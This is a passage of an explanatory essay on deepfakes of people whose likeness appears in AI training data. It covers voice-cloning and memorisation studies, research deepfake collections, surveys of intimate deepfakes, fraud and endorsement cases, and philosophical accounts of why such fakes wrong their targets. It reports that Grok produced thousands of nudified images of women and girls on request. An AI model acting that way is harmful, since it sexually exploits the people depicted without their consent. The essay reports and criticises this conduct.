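The model trained without the ten speakers' recordings copied their voices almost as well as the model trained with them. On this measure, recordings of two different people score about 0.17, and the clones score about 0.54 points higher. Being in the training data accounted for 0.021 points of that difference, or 4 percent. Some of that 0.021 may be chance, since the comparison speakers' score also fell by 0.006 after retraining.

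*Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning* (2026) also notes that deleting someone's recordings from the training data does not stop a zero-shot system from copying their voice. Engineers who want to prevent this therefore try to block the voice itself. The method in Lee, Shin and Lee's *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (2026) works whether or not the person was in the training data.

Kim and colleagues tested one speech model and ten speakers, and results for faces may differ somewhat. But there is no obvious reason to expect a large difference, because developers also build face systems to copy people who were not in the training footage.

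The result would change if a large group stayed out. TalkVid's results for African speakers suggest that the quality of a fake of the nurse depends partly on how many people of similar appearance and speech are in the data, whether or not the nurse is one of them. The nurse's footage also improves fakes of other people. Since a system's users can copy anyone, nearly all the people they fake will be people other than the nurse.

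### Memorised identities

In February 2026 Pan Tianhong, the founder of the Chinese technology channel MediaStorm, tried ByteDance's new video model, Seedance 2.0. CGTN quotes him as saying that he uploaded only his face, with no text and no recording. TechNode reports that the model produced a video with a voice almost identical to his. Sixth Tone's *Viral Deepfake Demo Prompts ByteDance to Limit New AI Video Tool* reports that the model also recreated his office and showed him from behind, all from one photo.

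A photograph contains no voice, so if the voice really was Pan's, the model had either learned it in training or got it from other data the service could reach. If the model learned it in training, Pan is a *memorised identity*, a person whom a trained system can reproduce without a full sample. Memorisation could raise a person's risk in a way that zero-shot cloning does not, because a faker could work from a partial sample.

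ByteDance responded within days by no longer accepting photos or videos of real people as references in Jimeng, the Chinese app that offered the model. TechNode reports that Jimeng and another ByteDance app, Doubao, also began requiring users to record their own face and voice live before creating an avatar. ByteDance later added the model to its video editor CapCut, where it blocks input images that contain real faces, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. These measures limit what users can upload but do not change the trained model, so any voice it had memorised would still be there.

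Pan concluded that ByteDance had trained the model extensively on his company's videos (Shangbao, 2026). That is plausible, but the demonstration does not prove it, and ByteDance has not disclosed the training data. A model can predict something about a voice from a face, such as the speaker's sex and rough age, so the voice may just have been a good guess. That is not the most likely explanation, since the listeners tested by Barrington and colleagues rarely mistook two similar-sounding strangers for the same person. But Pan knew whose voice he was listening for, and the news reports include no similarity score or blind comparison. The office is harder to explain as a guess, unless part of it was visible in the photo.

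Even if Pan's videos were in the training footage, they may not have come from a public dataset. Researchers at ByteDance, which owns TikTok, took most of the footage for X-Actor from unnamed online platforms. Pan is also a celebrity with a large body of published video, so his case is weak evidence of the risk to someone with one interview on a small health channel.

A proper test would compare people with hundreds of videos online to people with hardly any. Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *NAMESAKES*, did something close to this for image models, using names instead of photos as the input and checking faces instead of voices. They chose 1,269 people with pages on English Wikipedia, spread fairly evenly from the very famous to the obscure, and used page views as the measure of fame. They then asked four image models, two versions each of Stable Diffusion XL and Flux, for four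 pictures of each named person. A face-recognition network turned each picture into an identity embedding, and did the same for a real photo. The memorisation score is the average similarity between the generated faces and the real one:

s = (e₁ · e + e₂ · e + e₃ · e + e₄ · e) / 4

Here e₁ to e₄ are the embeddings of the four generated faces and e is the embedding of the real photo. More famous people tended to score higher on all four models, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.53, so fame accounts for only 13 to 28 percent of the variation in the score.

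Alper and colleagues also wanted a test that needs no real photo, so that people could check whether a model knows their face without handing over a picture. For comparison, they made up a similar name for each real one, such as "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster. When a model has not memorised a face for a name, it generates a plausible stranger, and often a different stranger each time. The researchers measured how far the four faces spread around their average ē:

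δ = (|e₁ − ē|² + |e₂ − ē|² + |e₃ − ē|² + |e₄ − ē|²) / 4

Each embedding has length 1, so four identical faces give a spread of 0, and four faces with nothing in common give 0.75. On one of the Stable Diffusion models, the spread for made-up names averaged 0.58. A second score measured how closely a name's average face resembled the faces the model produced for other names, because strangers tend to look alike.

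A simple classifier used the two scores to tell real names from made-up ones. Given one name of each kind, it had a 0.86 chance of ranking them correctly on that Stable Diffusion model and a 0.77 to 0.79 chance on the other three. Guessing would give 0.5. For the more famous half of the people, the best figure rose to 0.95. For the least famous tenth, the figures were between 0.41 and 0.56, about the same as guessing, so the scores did little to separate obscure people's names from invented ones.

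Even the least famous people in this test had Wikipedia pages, so none of these models is likely to have memorised the nurse's face under the nurse's name. The least famous tenth is only about 127 people, though, and a name is only one way to get a model to produce someone's likeness; Pan used a photo. All four models also learned from still pictures rather than video. The face-recognition scores matched human judgements of similarity well for White faces (a correlation of 0.74) but poorly for Asian ones (0.36).

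Memorisation also depends heavily on the model. For the actor Casey Wilson, both Stable Diffusion models scored above 0.37 and both Flux models below 0.07. Alper and colleagues mention that users have speculated that Flux's developers rewrote the training captions or removed names from them. The test can also help someone making fakes, since it shows which people a model can already reproduce, and the researchers recommend using it only for audits.

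Repetition and specific captions probably explain the link with fame. According to *TACO* (2026), a study of memorisation in image models, training gives more weight to repeated examples, and a specific caption strengthens the link between a picture and the words that retrieve it. A film star appears in thousands of pictures, many captioned with the star's name. The average ID in SpeakerVid-5M has about 63 clips, and the machine-written descriptions cover movements and facial expressions. If the nurse had 63 clips, that would still be some repetition, and there would be more if a developer combined overlapping datasets without removing the duplicates, as the VividHead team did.

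Tests on video models are scarcer. *From Gist to Verbatim* (2026) reports one in which researchers added a small trainable part to a video model, CogVideoX-2b, and trained that part on one clip at a time. The clips showed breaking waves, an octopus, a butterfly and a spinning top. As training went on, the output went from loosely resembling the clip to reproducing it. So video models can store a clip when training concentrates on it, but the test did not include clips of people or check whether a model stores one clip among millions.

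Speech models usually learn voices without names attached. When Kim and colleagues gave VoiceBox a text without a voice sample, the voice it produced depended on the random noise it started from. That leaves no obvious way to retrieve a particular speaker's voice from the training data, although a random voice could still resemble someone.

### Deepfakes made for research

Training a deepfake detector takes many fakes, and developers have often made them from videos of people in public datasets. VoxCeleb2 has been a popular source. Khalid, Tariq and colleagues (2021) made *FakeAVCeleb* from one short video of each of 500 celebrities in VoxCeleb2. They cloned each person's voice and used a commercial face-recognition service to find the most similar-looking people of the same sex and ethnic group. They then swapped faces between these people and adjusted the lips to match the sound, producing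 19,500 fakes.

For *AV-Deepfake1M*, Cai, Hayat and colleagues (2023) altered real interviews with celebrities. A program transcribed each video, and the researchers told ChatGPT to reverse the meaning by changing a few words, with one change for every ten seconds or part of ten seconds. They generated the new words in the speaker's voice, using either a zero-shot system or one of 721 voice models, each trained on one speaker for about three hours on a graphics processor. Another program matched the lips to the new words. All but a few words in the finished clip may be genuine. Twenty-five people with experience of video manipulation correctly judged 69 percent of a sample of real and fake clips, compared with 84 percent for an earlier collection.

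A larger version, *AV-Deepfake1M++* (Cai, Chuchra and colleagues, 2025), added TED speakers from LRS3 and people from EngageNet, a dataset of recorded conversations.

| Collection | People faked | Fakes | Fakes per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| FakeAVCeleb | 500 | 19,500 | 39 |
| AV-Deepfake1M | 2,068 | 860,039 | 416 |
| AV-Deepfake1M++ | 7,109 | 1,423,218 | 200 |

Here the dataset clearly raised the risk. The researchers chose these celebrities because VoxCeleb2 already had labelled footage of them, not because of who they were. AV-Deepfake1M includes 2,068 people, about a third of everyone in VoxCeleb2, so being in VoxCeleb2 gave a person about a one in three chance of being faked in this project alone. The addition of TED speakers extends the practice to less well-known people.

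Few if any of them agreed to it. Khalid and colleagues list the number of "agreeing subjects" in each of nine deepfake collections, including 0 of 500 in their own. According to the same list, everyone in the Deepfake Detection Challenge collection agreed, as did all 403 people in a Korean collection and all 100 in DeeperForensics, so such collections can be made with consent.

These fakes are far less dangerous than a scammer's. The researchers do not post them as real, and detectors trained on them may one day protect the same celebrities. Khalid and colleagues review requests for access, and AV-Deepfake1M's licence restricts it to research. But people can break the licence, and a copied clip of a celebrity saying the opposite of what they said would be ready-made disinformation. Both AV-Deepfake1M papers acknowledge the possibility of misuse. The 2025 paper also names privacy leakage as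 a risk and suggests simulated data as a remedy.

### What changes if one person is left out

Leaving someone out of a dataset removes one possible source of reference footage. How much that helps depends on how many others there are. Here is an invented example. A faker looks for footage of a person in n places and has a chance p of finding something usable in each, independently of the others. The chance of finding something somewhere is:

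P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one half, the results are:

| Number of sources | Chance that the faker finds footage | Drop if one source disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97% | 3 points |
| 4 | 94% | 6 points |
| 3 | 88% | 13 points |
| 2 | 75% | 25 points |
| 1 | 50% | 50 points |

A vlogger with videos on several platforms is near the top of this table, where removing one source barely helps. Removing a source helps a great deal near the bottom, but deleting the nurse's dataset entry may do little, even though the nurse gave only one interview. The dataset's clips come from that interview, which stays on YouTube after the dataset maker deletes the entry. If a faker has, say, a 90 percent chance of finding the interview and a 2 percent chance of finding the nurse in the dataset, the chance of finding at least one of them is 1 − 0.10 × 0.98, or 90.2 percent. Leaving the nurse out of the dataset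 lowers that to 90 percent.

The example also overstates the benefit of removal because it treats the sources as independent, which real sources seldom are. A faker who knows the nurse's full name and employer will probably find several, while one who knows neither may find none. If all five sources succeeded or failed together, taking away one would change nothing. The dataset becomes important when it holds the last copy. Once the channel has deleted the interview, leaving the nurse out of a collection that stores the video would lower the chance from 2 percent to zero in the same example.

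Leaving a person out of a dataset has a different effect on the other three ways. As the VoiceBox experiment showed, leaving out a few people hardly affects how well a general system copies them. It would prevent a model from memorising a person, but only if their footage did not also reach the model through another collection, which is hard to ensure for Pan and easier for the nurse. It can completely prevent a person's use in research deepfakes. Someone missing from VoxCeleb2 could not have been among the 2,068 people in AV-Deepfake1M, since Cai and colleagues took all their real videos from it.

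Outside research, being in a dataset rarely affects the first of the three chances, that someone tries to fake the person at all. Someone who wants to fake the nurse in particular, such as a former partner or a fraudster after the hospital's money, starts with the nurse and then looks for footage. A former partner may already have years of photos and voice messages.

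## What happens to people who are faked, and who are they?

A deepfake can hurt the person it copies, the people who see or hear it, or both. In *Mimetic AI Systems*, Bukingolts (2025) separates the *operator*, who makes and spreads the copy, from the *target*, whose likeness it uses, and the *audience*, who see or hear it. If someone's former partner made a sexual video of them, the target would be hurt. If a fraudster cloned someone's voice and called their parents for money, the parents, as the audience, would lose the money. If the operator is the only audience, the target may never find out.

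### Intimate deepfakes: how common they are

An *intimate deepfake* shows a person nude or in sexual acts without their consent. Estimates of the share of people this has happened to range from about 1 percent to more than a third.

*Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) reports the largest survey of adults, in which the polling firm YouGov questioned 16,693 people in ten countries in mid-2023. A 2024 paper by the same three researchers and Colleen Berryessa also covered ten countries but counted only deepfakes. Desroches, Hull and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,700 people in England and Wales for the police's chief scientific adviser. Jacob Paul reported the survey's figure on victims for the broadcaster LBC.

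Three other surveys questioned young people. Thorn, an American organisation that works against child sexual abuse, published *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* in 2025. UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) draws on household surveys of about 1,000 children in each of eleven countries. Audacy's *Deepfake nudes have victimized one-third of teens* reports the highest estimate, from George Mason University.

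| People asked | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 16,693 adults, ten countries | since age 18, someone digitally altered an image to show them nude or in a sexual way | 8.0% |
| Adults, ten countries (2024 paper) | someone made deepfake nude or sexual images of them | 1.2% |
| 1,700 people aged 16 and over, England and Wales | someone used their identity in a sexual or intimate deepfake | 7% |
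| 1,200 people aged 13 to 20, United States | someone made a deepfake nude of them | 6% |
| About 11,000 children aged 12 to 17, eleven countries | in the past year, someone turned their image into a sexually explicit deepfake | about 4% in some countries |
| 557 people aged 13 to 18, United States | someone used AI to make sexual images of them without consent | over a third |

The first two figures differ mostly because the questions were worded differently. The 8.0 percent includes any altered picture, even a crude paste-up made in an ordinary photo editor, which people have been making for decades. The 2023 answers also predate most of the generators in use now.

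The George Mason figure is about six times Thorn's, though both surveys questioned American teenagers. The difference is too large to be due to chance in samples of this size, so it must come from how the researchers found their respondents or what they asked. Thorn's figure is closer to the other surveys' figures and is safer to use. UNICEF multiplied its national rates by each country's number of internet-using children and estimated that at least 1.2 million children in the eleven countries had been victims within a year.

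Even accurate surveys miss victims who don't know they have been faked. Thorn's sample included 24 young people who said they had made deepfake nudes of others, and 27 percent of them had never shown the images to anyone. That is only six or seven people, but it is enough to show that some targets would honestly say they had not been faked. There is also no good year-to-year data. Thorn's newer survey, *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026), combines deepfake nudes with sexual extortion and the sharing of real nudes, so its figures cannot show whether deepfakes have become more common.

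Around the end of 2025, users of the social network X found that its chatbot, Grok, would edit photographs on request to make people appear undressed. Most requests were for images of women and girls. According to a 24-hour count on 5 and 6 January 2026, Grok produced 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudified images an hour, or about 160,000 in total.

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) measured how often public requests to Grok for images ended in an intimate picture of someone without their consent. Of the 50,041 conversations whose pictures the researchers could still retrieve, a program flagged 2,643. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05 percent of the total. Excluding the 57 in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture leaves 2.94 percent. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers did not hand-check the conversations the program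 passed over, and some of the worst pictures may no longer have been online.

### What intimate deepfakes do to victims

Umbach and colleagues asked 3,189 victims about the consequences, but this group also includes people whose real images someone had taken, stolen, shared or threatened to share. Of the whole group, 61.4 percent reported at least one harm, and a third reported damage to their mental health. Women were 1.69 times as likely as men to report mental health damage, and twice as likely to say the perpetrator had also abused them in other ways. Men more often said they were fine with what happened or found it funny. Some victims reported no effect because nobody else had seen the images.

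Thirty-one percent of the victims had told no one. For every action on the list, more of the people who took it called it unhelpful than helpful. Paul reports that 51 percent of the victims of sexual deepfakes in England and Wales had gone to the police. Those victims were 7 percent of the sample, or about 120 people, so about 60 had gone to the police.

Victims may stay silent partly because other people take the offence lightly. According to Science & Technology in Policing's *New Research Highlights Public Attitudes Towards Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes*, 92 percent of those surveyed agreed that sexual deepfakes are harmful, yet many thought phone theft more damaging. The survey team worries that this discourages victims from coming forward. The team's review of earlier research found that the psychological effects can resemble those of sexual assault.

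Young victims also seek less help than other young people think they would in their place. In Thorn's survey, 62 percent of those who had never been targeted thought they would tell a parent or another trusted adult, while 34 percent of the 82 victims had told a parent or trusted family member. The victims' most common response, at 48 percent, was to block the person responsible, which stops the messages but does not remove the existing images.

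The damage can spread to school and work. Common Sense Media (2026), an American organisation that studies children and media, describes a Louisiana middle school that expelled a girl for starting a fight with a boy she had accused of making AI nude images of her and her friends. In the same report, 12 percent of high school students had heard of sexual deepfakes of someone connected with their school.

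Rana Ayyub, an investigative journalist in India, condemned the government in 2018 over the rape of an eight-year-old girl. Her opponents then circulated a doctored pornographic video of her amid a stream of rape and death threats. Ayyub later wrote that she still struggled with her mental health, and that the images came back whenever she took on a high-profile case. The video could harm her even if nobody believed it was real. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment by an international group of experts, intimate fakes in general can also cause harm even when viewers recognise them as artificial.

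### Fraud: the person copied and the person robbed

When deepfakes are used for fraud, the people deceived usually lose more than the person faked. In the summer of 2025 Judy Skene, an 86-year-old in Sault Ste. Marie, Ontario, saw a Facebook advertisement in which the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, seemed to promote a cryptocurrency platform. It promised that the Bank of Canada would back an investment of 350 Canadian dollars. Skene signed up, and a caller told her that her money had tripled. CTV News reported that over the following months she put in everything she had, including a $300,000 mortgage on her flat, and lost more than $900,000. A friend told the broadcaster that she came close to suicide.

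CTV later interviewed a second woman, Deborah Friesen, who lost $83,000 after seeing a similar video, according to the blog post *Your Face Is Not Yours* (SmarterArticles, 2026). Carney lost no money in either case. His face and voice were useful to the fraudsters because Canadians already knew and largely trusted the office he holds.

During Canada's 2025 election campaign, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2025), a Canadian research centre, identified more than 40 Facebook pages promoting fraudulent investments, with new ones appearing daily. It found seven different deepfakes of Carney in the pages' advertisements. Most imitated a CBC or CTV news broadcast, so the fraudsters exploited viewers' trust in the broadcasters as well as in him.

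Fraudsters also copy private people. In the grandparent scam, a caller pretends to be a grandchild who urgently needs money, and a cloned voice makes the call more believable. The caller must imitate someone the victim knows, so a celebrity's voice would not work, and a few seconds of an ordinary person's speech may be enough to make the clone. The grandchild loses nothing directly but may have to live with knowing that a copy of their voice was used to take a relative's savings.

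Nobody has a reliable total for losses to deepfakes. SmarterArticles reports that the FBI logged 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025, with losses of $893 million, or roughly $40,000 per complaint. Investment fraud accounted for about $632 million of the losses. The FBI calls the figures a minimum, but they cover every kind of AI-related complaint, so the part due to deepfakes is unknown.

A more popular figure, $3.7 billion, is less reliable. News reports have presented it as the loss for 2026. The blog's post *Deepfakes Did Not Steal Your Face* (2026) traced it to a chart by Surfshark, a VPN company. The chart covers January 2020 to June 2026 and counts only losses that the media reported. Surfshark's charts also contradict each other. One puts losses on social media from 2020 to 2023 at $128 million, while another puts losses from all sources in the same years at $83 million.

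### False endorsements

A false endorsement can harm both viewers, who may buy a useless product, and the target, who appears to have vouched for it. Full Fact's *How academics are being deepfaked on TikTok and Instagram to promote supplements* (2025) describes the recorded case nearest to the nurse's, in which fakers turned David Taylor-Robinson, a children's public health doctor at the University of Liverpool, into an expert on the menopause. In one video, his likeness explained a made-up symptom called "thermometer leg" and then recommended a probiotic from a supplements company. The video had more than 365,000 views, and some of the comments came from women who thought he had described their own condition.

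A colleague told Taylor-Robinson about the videos on 11 August 2025. His university complained to TikTok, which found no violation. After he and his children complained too, TikTok made the videos harder to find but left them up. It banned the account only after Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, wrote to it on 24 September. TikTok blamed a moderation error.

Full Fact found other accounts doing the same with doctors and academics in Britain and the United States. Many linked to the same supplements company, which said it had no connection with them. The company pays people commission for sales, and Full Fact found a web page that teaches readers to earn it by impersonating people, and advises them on whom to copy. This suggests that a health worker with a clear, friendly manner on camera is an attractive target, whether or not they are well known.

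Influencers are attractive targets for a different reason, which is that their followers already trust their taste. In September 2026, Arielle Pardes reported in the Guardian that Emily Schuman, who writes the lifestyle blog Cupcakes and Cashmere, had been faked in at least three promotions. One showed her holding a vial of a weight-loss drug, according to SmarterArticles. Her followers noticed first because the product was so unlike her, and they filled her inbox with questions. She and her manager needed weeks to get that advertisement off Meta's platforms, and another, for cosmetics, was still running when Pardes wrote.

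Michel Janse's followers also recognised a fake quickly. In Marketing Brew's *Deepfakes are spreading, putting creator and brand safety at risk* (2024), Janse describes learning on her honeymoon that she was in an advertisement for erectile-dysfunction pills. In it, she appears to talk about the problems of a husband named Michael, though she has no husband of that name. The fakers took the footage, which shows her in her own clothes and bedroom, from a 33-minute YouTube video about her divorce that she called "by far the most personal thing I've ever shared".

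### Political fakes

Politicians worry about deepfakes that change what voters believe, and some deepfakes do reach large audiences. DFRLab, a group that investigates online disinformation, traced one fake video of Carney in *Deepfake video of Canadian Prime Minister reaches millions on TikTok, X* (2025). The video began on TikTok, and within days of the 2025 election people were posting it repeatedly on X. DFRLab found eighteen such posts, two of which had millions of views. The video also appeared on Facebook and Instagram, where one copy had nearly 19,000 views.

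A view is weak evidence of harm, since it doesn't show that the viewer believed the video or changed their mind. Öhman wrote in *Who Are the Targets of Deepfakes?* (2025) that there is no known case of a significant share of the public believing a doctored recording for long. According to SmarterArticles, Shaina Raza's position paper *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026) argues that researchers prepared for mass political deception, which fell far short of the expected scale, and neglected the abuse of private people that did occur. By Raza's count, about 71 percent of research on detecting deepfakes concerns face-swap videos of public figures, and less than 1 percent concerns intimate images.

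Counting only successful deceptions would leave out cases like Ayyub's, though. The video of her was also a political fake, and it made her work as a journalist more painful.

### Lost work

Deepfakes can take work away from performers. In one kind, a faker takes a performer's video and replaces the face, keeping the body and movements. Fortune (2024) interviewed a creator named Suarez, who had heard from others about a video that looked just like hers with somebody else's face on it, and who knew of many more. Such copies compete with the originals for viewers, and small changes make it hard for automatic systems to match the two. Pornographic face swaps use a performer's body in the same way, so both the performer and the person whose face is added may not have agreed.

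A false endorsement takes for free what an advertiser would normally pay for. Marketing Brew reports that Meta paid celebrities including Tom Brady handsomely to use their likenesses in its AI characters. A fake can also make a person's real endorsements worth less, if followers start to doubt every advertisement the person appears in. The potential losses are large, since SmarterArticles cites a forecast that American companies will spend $21.1 billion on creator marketing in 2026. But neither article gives a figure for what anyone has lost, and the case for this harm rests on a few people's accounts and a reasonable economic argument.

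### Who the targets are

Women make up nearly all the targets on pornographic deepfake sites, while most targets on mainstream platforms are men. People usually support the first claim with a 2023 report by the company Home Security Heroes, which found that 99 percent of the people in pornographic deepfakes are women. Öhman considers the methods of that report questionable, along with those of a 2019 report that found only women, but nobody seems to dispute that most of the people in pornographic deepfakes are women.

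For his own study, Öhman searched TikTok and YouTube for "deepfake" in 2023 and removed commentary and cartoon characters from the results by hand. That left 722 TikTok videos and 137 YouTube videos that copied a real person.

| | TikTok | YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| Male targets | 72% | 89% |
| White targets | 61.5% | 87% |
| Entertainers | 58% | 75.5% |

On TikTok, most of the deepfakes showing women came from a single dance trend that reused one unidentified woman's face. Excluding that trend, only 9 percent of the videos showed women. The typical video put a famous actor in another actor's film or showed presidents trading insults over a computer game, and Öhman found little political point in any of them.

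The study's method largely determined this result. Both platforms ban pornography, and TikTok also prohibits deepfakes of private individuals, even when they are labelled. A search for "deepfake" finds videos whose makers admit what they are, and fraudsters don't label their advertisements that way. The study therefore describes jokes and tributes, which usually feature famous men, and provides no evidence about the targets of scams.

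In some surveys, men report intimate fakes at higher rates than women. Among the adults Umbach and colleagues questioned, 9.4 percent of men and 6.6 percent of women reported an altered sexual image. An Australian-led survey from 2022, which *Behind the Deepfake* (2024) cites, also found higher rates among men. In Thorn's survey, younger teenage boys and young adult women had the highest rate, at 10 percent each.

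These findings are compatible with sites full of women. The sites hold what people publish for strangers, and celebrities have always dominated them. Surveys also pick up images made for other purposes, such as a friend's joke or a fake nude that a blackmailer sends to a man to extort money. Some men may also be reporting crude edits that women would be less likely to think of when answering. In Thorn's small group of young creators, 74 percent said that they had made images of females, which suggests that women are targeted more often. Women also report worse consequences. The claim that intimate deepfakes fall overwhelmingly on women therefore holds for those that circulate publicly, and probably for the serious harm, but not for every altered image.

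Victims of image abuse also tend to know the person responsible. Almost half of the perpetrators in the survey by Umbach and colleagues were current or former partners, and the *International AI Safety Report* describes sexual deepfakes as a growing tool of abuse within relationships. For the nurse, an intimate fake is more likely to come from an acquaintance than a stranger, while a fake endorsement is more likely to come from a stranger.

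### Where the footage came from

Investigators and victims have identified the original pictures in a number of cases:

| Target | Kind of fake | Where the footage came from |
|---|---|---|
| David Taylor-Robinson | supplement advertisements | a filmed public health conference and a parliamentary committee hearing |
| Duncan Selbie, former head of Public Health England | supplement advertisements | apparently a talk at the same conference |
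| Michel Janse | pill advertisement | her own YouTube video |
| Emily Schuman | weight-loss drug advertisement | a selfie on Instagram |
| Girls at Westfield High School, New Jersey, 2023 | intimate images | ordinary photos on social media |
| Women and girls in South Korea, 2024 | intimate images | often photos on Instagram, Facebook and the messaging service KakaoTalk |

None of these cases leads to a research dataset. The South Korean cases show most clearly how people trade intimate deepfakes. Members of Telegram groups supplied pictures of women they often knew, such as classmates, teachers and relatives. Bots turned the pictures into sexual images, which members then shared or sold, often with the victim's phone number or social media name. South Korean police recorded more than 800 deepfake sex crimes in the first nine months of 2024, compared with 156 in all of 2021, and most of the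 victims and offenders were teenagers. These groups wanted pictures of particular people, so a dataset of strangers with arbitrary speaker IDs would have been almost useless to them.

However, the evidence rarely shows whether a faker found a recording through a dataset. People trace a fake by recognising the room, the clothes or the occasion, which identifies the original recording but not how the faker reached it. SpeakerVid-5M lists YouTube addresses, so a clip found through the dataset would look the same as one found by searching YouTube. Only the faker's own records would show which it was, and few cases uncover them.

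Still, the simpler explanation fits better. Taylor-Robinson and Selbie spoke at the same conference, which suggests that somebody searched for credible health experts, found that event's recordings and used them. The only deepfakes shown to have come from datasets are still the ones the researchers made themselves.

The software used in the harmful cases may also have been trained on footage of people in the datasets. Full Fact and Marketing Brew do not identify the software used to make the supplement and pill advertisements, so we cannot tell whose footage it was trained on.

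## What wrong is done if the footage was public and nobody is deceived?

Nearly all the harm in the cases so far came from other people seeing a fake, and most of it from their believing it. Suppose instead that a colleague makes a deepfake of the nurse from the YouTube interview, and either labels every frame "made with AI" or never shows it to anybody. Nobody loses money or forms a false idea of the nurse. Many people would still say that the colleague had wronged the nurse, and philosophers disagree about why. Their answers also bear on people whose footage is in a dataset but who are never faked.

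### Being shown in ways one would object to

The philosopher Adrienne de Ruiter (2021) argues in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes* that deepfakes are not wrong in themselves. She judges them by whether the person shown would object, whether the fake deceives viewers, and what its maker intended. A husband who puts his wife into a late-night talk show does not deceive her, and a synthetic voice helps someone whom illness has left unable to speak. But intent alone can make a fake wrong. De Ruiter imagines an extremist politician's campaign team secretly ordering a recording in which the politician stirs up hatred of a minority. The politician agrees to it, and the recording is openly fake so that the politician can disown it. It is still wrong because its makers want to raise ethnic tension and win votes.

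If the colleague labels the fake and means no harm, whether it is wrong depends on whether the nurse would object. De Ruiter starts from Kant's principle that nobody may treat another person merely as a means. A faker who overrides someone's will does that, but so do many other people, and the principle does not explain why faces and voices matter so much. To explain this, she draws on Maurice Merleau-Ponty, a French philosopher who held that people are their bodies rather than having them. Other people know us by our face and voice, and we become who we are in their eyes partly through how we present ourselves. A realistic fake takes away our control over that process. One woman whose face had been put into a sexual video told a journalist that she desperately wanted to say "That's not me!"

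De Ruiter concludes that people have a moral right to *digital self-representation*, meaning that others may not manipulate recordings of their face or voice to show them realistically in ways they would object to. She also calls such a fake a kind of reversed plagiarism, because the faker credits their own invention to somebody else. A label removes most of the false credit, since viewers know that the nurse did not say the words, but the fake still uses the nurse's face against the nurse's will.

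Satire is the hardest case for this right. In 2018 BuzzFeed published a video warning about deepfakes, in which Barack Obama seems to insult Donald Trump until a split screen shows the comedian Jordan Peele speaking the words. On de Ruiter's account, the video was wrong if Obama would have objected to it, and politicians object to a great deal of satire. The right she defends is narrow, however. It does not let people control how others portray them in general, so satirists may still write, draw or do impressions. That protects most satire but not Peele's video, which made its point by looking real. It seems better to treat the target's objection as a strong reason against making such a video, but one that a public interest can sometimes outweigh. This would make the right weaker than the "fundamental moral right" de Ruiter wants.

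Labels on satire can also fail. *Deepfakes, Deep Harms* (Rini and Cohen 2022) describes a 2018 video, released by a Flemish socialist party, in which a fake Donald Trump urged Belgium to leave the Paris climate agreement. He said in the last line that the video was fake, but some commenters on the party's Facebook page still believed it was real.

The dead cannot object to a deepfake, so De Ruiter would ask the next of kin, who are usually best placed to know what the person would have wanted. The Dalí museum in Florida has a deepfake of the painter greet visitors. He left no surviving relatives, so the Dalí Foundation in Spain gave permission. The case of the actor Robin Williams fits her account well because he left an instruction in his will, which forbids commercial use of his voice and image for 25 years. Without an instruction, relatives may disagree or may want the money, and the decision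 then reflects their wishes rather than the dead person's.

### A deepfake that nobody else sees

A sexual deepfake would wrong its target even if nobody except the target saw it, according to de Ruiter. In 2020 Carl Öhman described a case in which the target does not see it either. Somebody makes a sexual deepfake from videos that a person has posted publicly. The technology guarantees that the person will never find out and that nobody else can ever get the file. Öhman thinks most people would call this wrong. Yet most people accept private sexual fantasies, which are also images that someone puts together from what they have seen. He calls the conflict the *pervert's dilemma*. It consists of three claims that cannot all be true:

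- Making the deepfake is wrong.
- Having the fantasy is normally not wrong.
- No morally important difference separates the two.

Part of this happens in real life, since some of the young people who told Thorn they had made deepfake nudes had kept them to themselves.

Öhman resolves this by considering the practice as well as the single case. Taken alone, he concludes, a deepfake kept private is no worse than a sexual fantasy. But men make and trade these videos, overwhelmingly of women, and together the videos help to reduce women to sexual objects. Removing any one video would hardly change the practice. The practice's effect on women also explains why a sexual fake of a film actress seems worse than one of a former president.

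Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at face value*, replies that a rich, white, heterosexual man would also have a complaint if someone made such a video of him. Gender inequality may therefore explain why the practice is worse for women, but not why making the video wrongs the person it copies. Öhman could answer that it doesn't wrong the man. The dispute would then depend on what people find intuitively wrong, and Öhman concedes that he has no data on this. Le and Döring (2026), in *Perspectives on Non-consensual Deepfake Pornography*, analysed Reddit discussions started by makers, victims and bystanders. They found support and moral reflection, but also people who played down the harm or were fascinated by the technology. Those discussions were not about Öhman's sealed-off case, but they are a reason to be careful about claims of what "most people" feel.

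Kirkpatrick's own account begins with wrongs that do no harm. A trespasser who leaves no trace still wrongs the owner of the land, and so does someone who secretly photographs a friend after promising not to. In both cases, one person bypasses another's authority to decide. Kirkpatrick argues that people have this authority over the use of their face and voice to generate new performances.

Kirkpatrick tests the idea with a case in which a pornographic actor has performed in a scene that anyone can watch. Somebody hires a body double to re-enact it frame by frame, then uses AI to put the actor's face on the double. The resulting video shows only what the actor did and reveals nothing new. The double agreed to take part, but could not agree on the actor's behalf. Kirkpatrick compares the maker to a creditor who steals a debtor's chequebook and forges a cheque for exactly the £50 owed. The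 amount is right, but only the debtor could authorise the payment. Labelling the video as a deepfake doesn't remove the wrong, just as admitting the forgery wouldn't make the cheque authorised.

Kirkpatrick's claim that de Ruiter's account cannot handle the double is too harsh, because an actor who objected to the copy would seem to meet her test. His criticism works better against her explanation of the sealed-off case. She traces the wrong to the way others come to see us, but in that case nobody's view of the target changes, except perhaps the maker's.

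A right this broad could forbid too much. People show hairdressers photographs of strangers, paint celebrities from published pictures and draw cruel cartoons of politicians, all without asking. Kirkpatrick allows these because the painter or cartoonist interprets the subject through their own skill. A deepfake program, by contrast, processes recordings of the subject's face to generate a performance that appears to be the subject's own. He treats fantasies as private thoughts that other people have no authority over.

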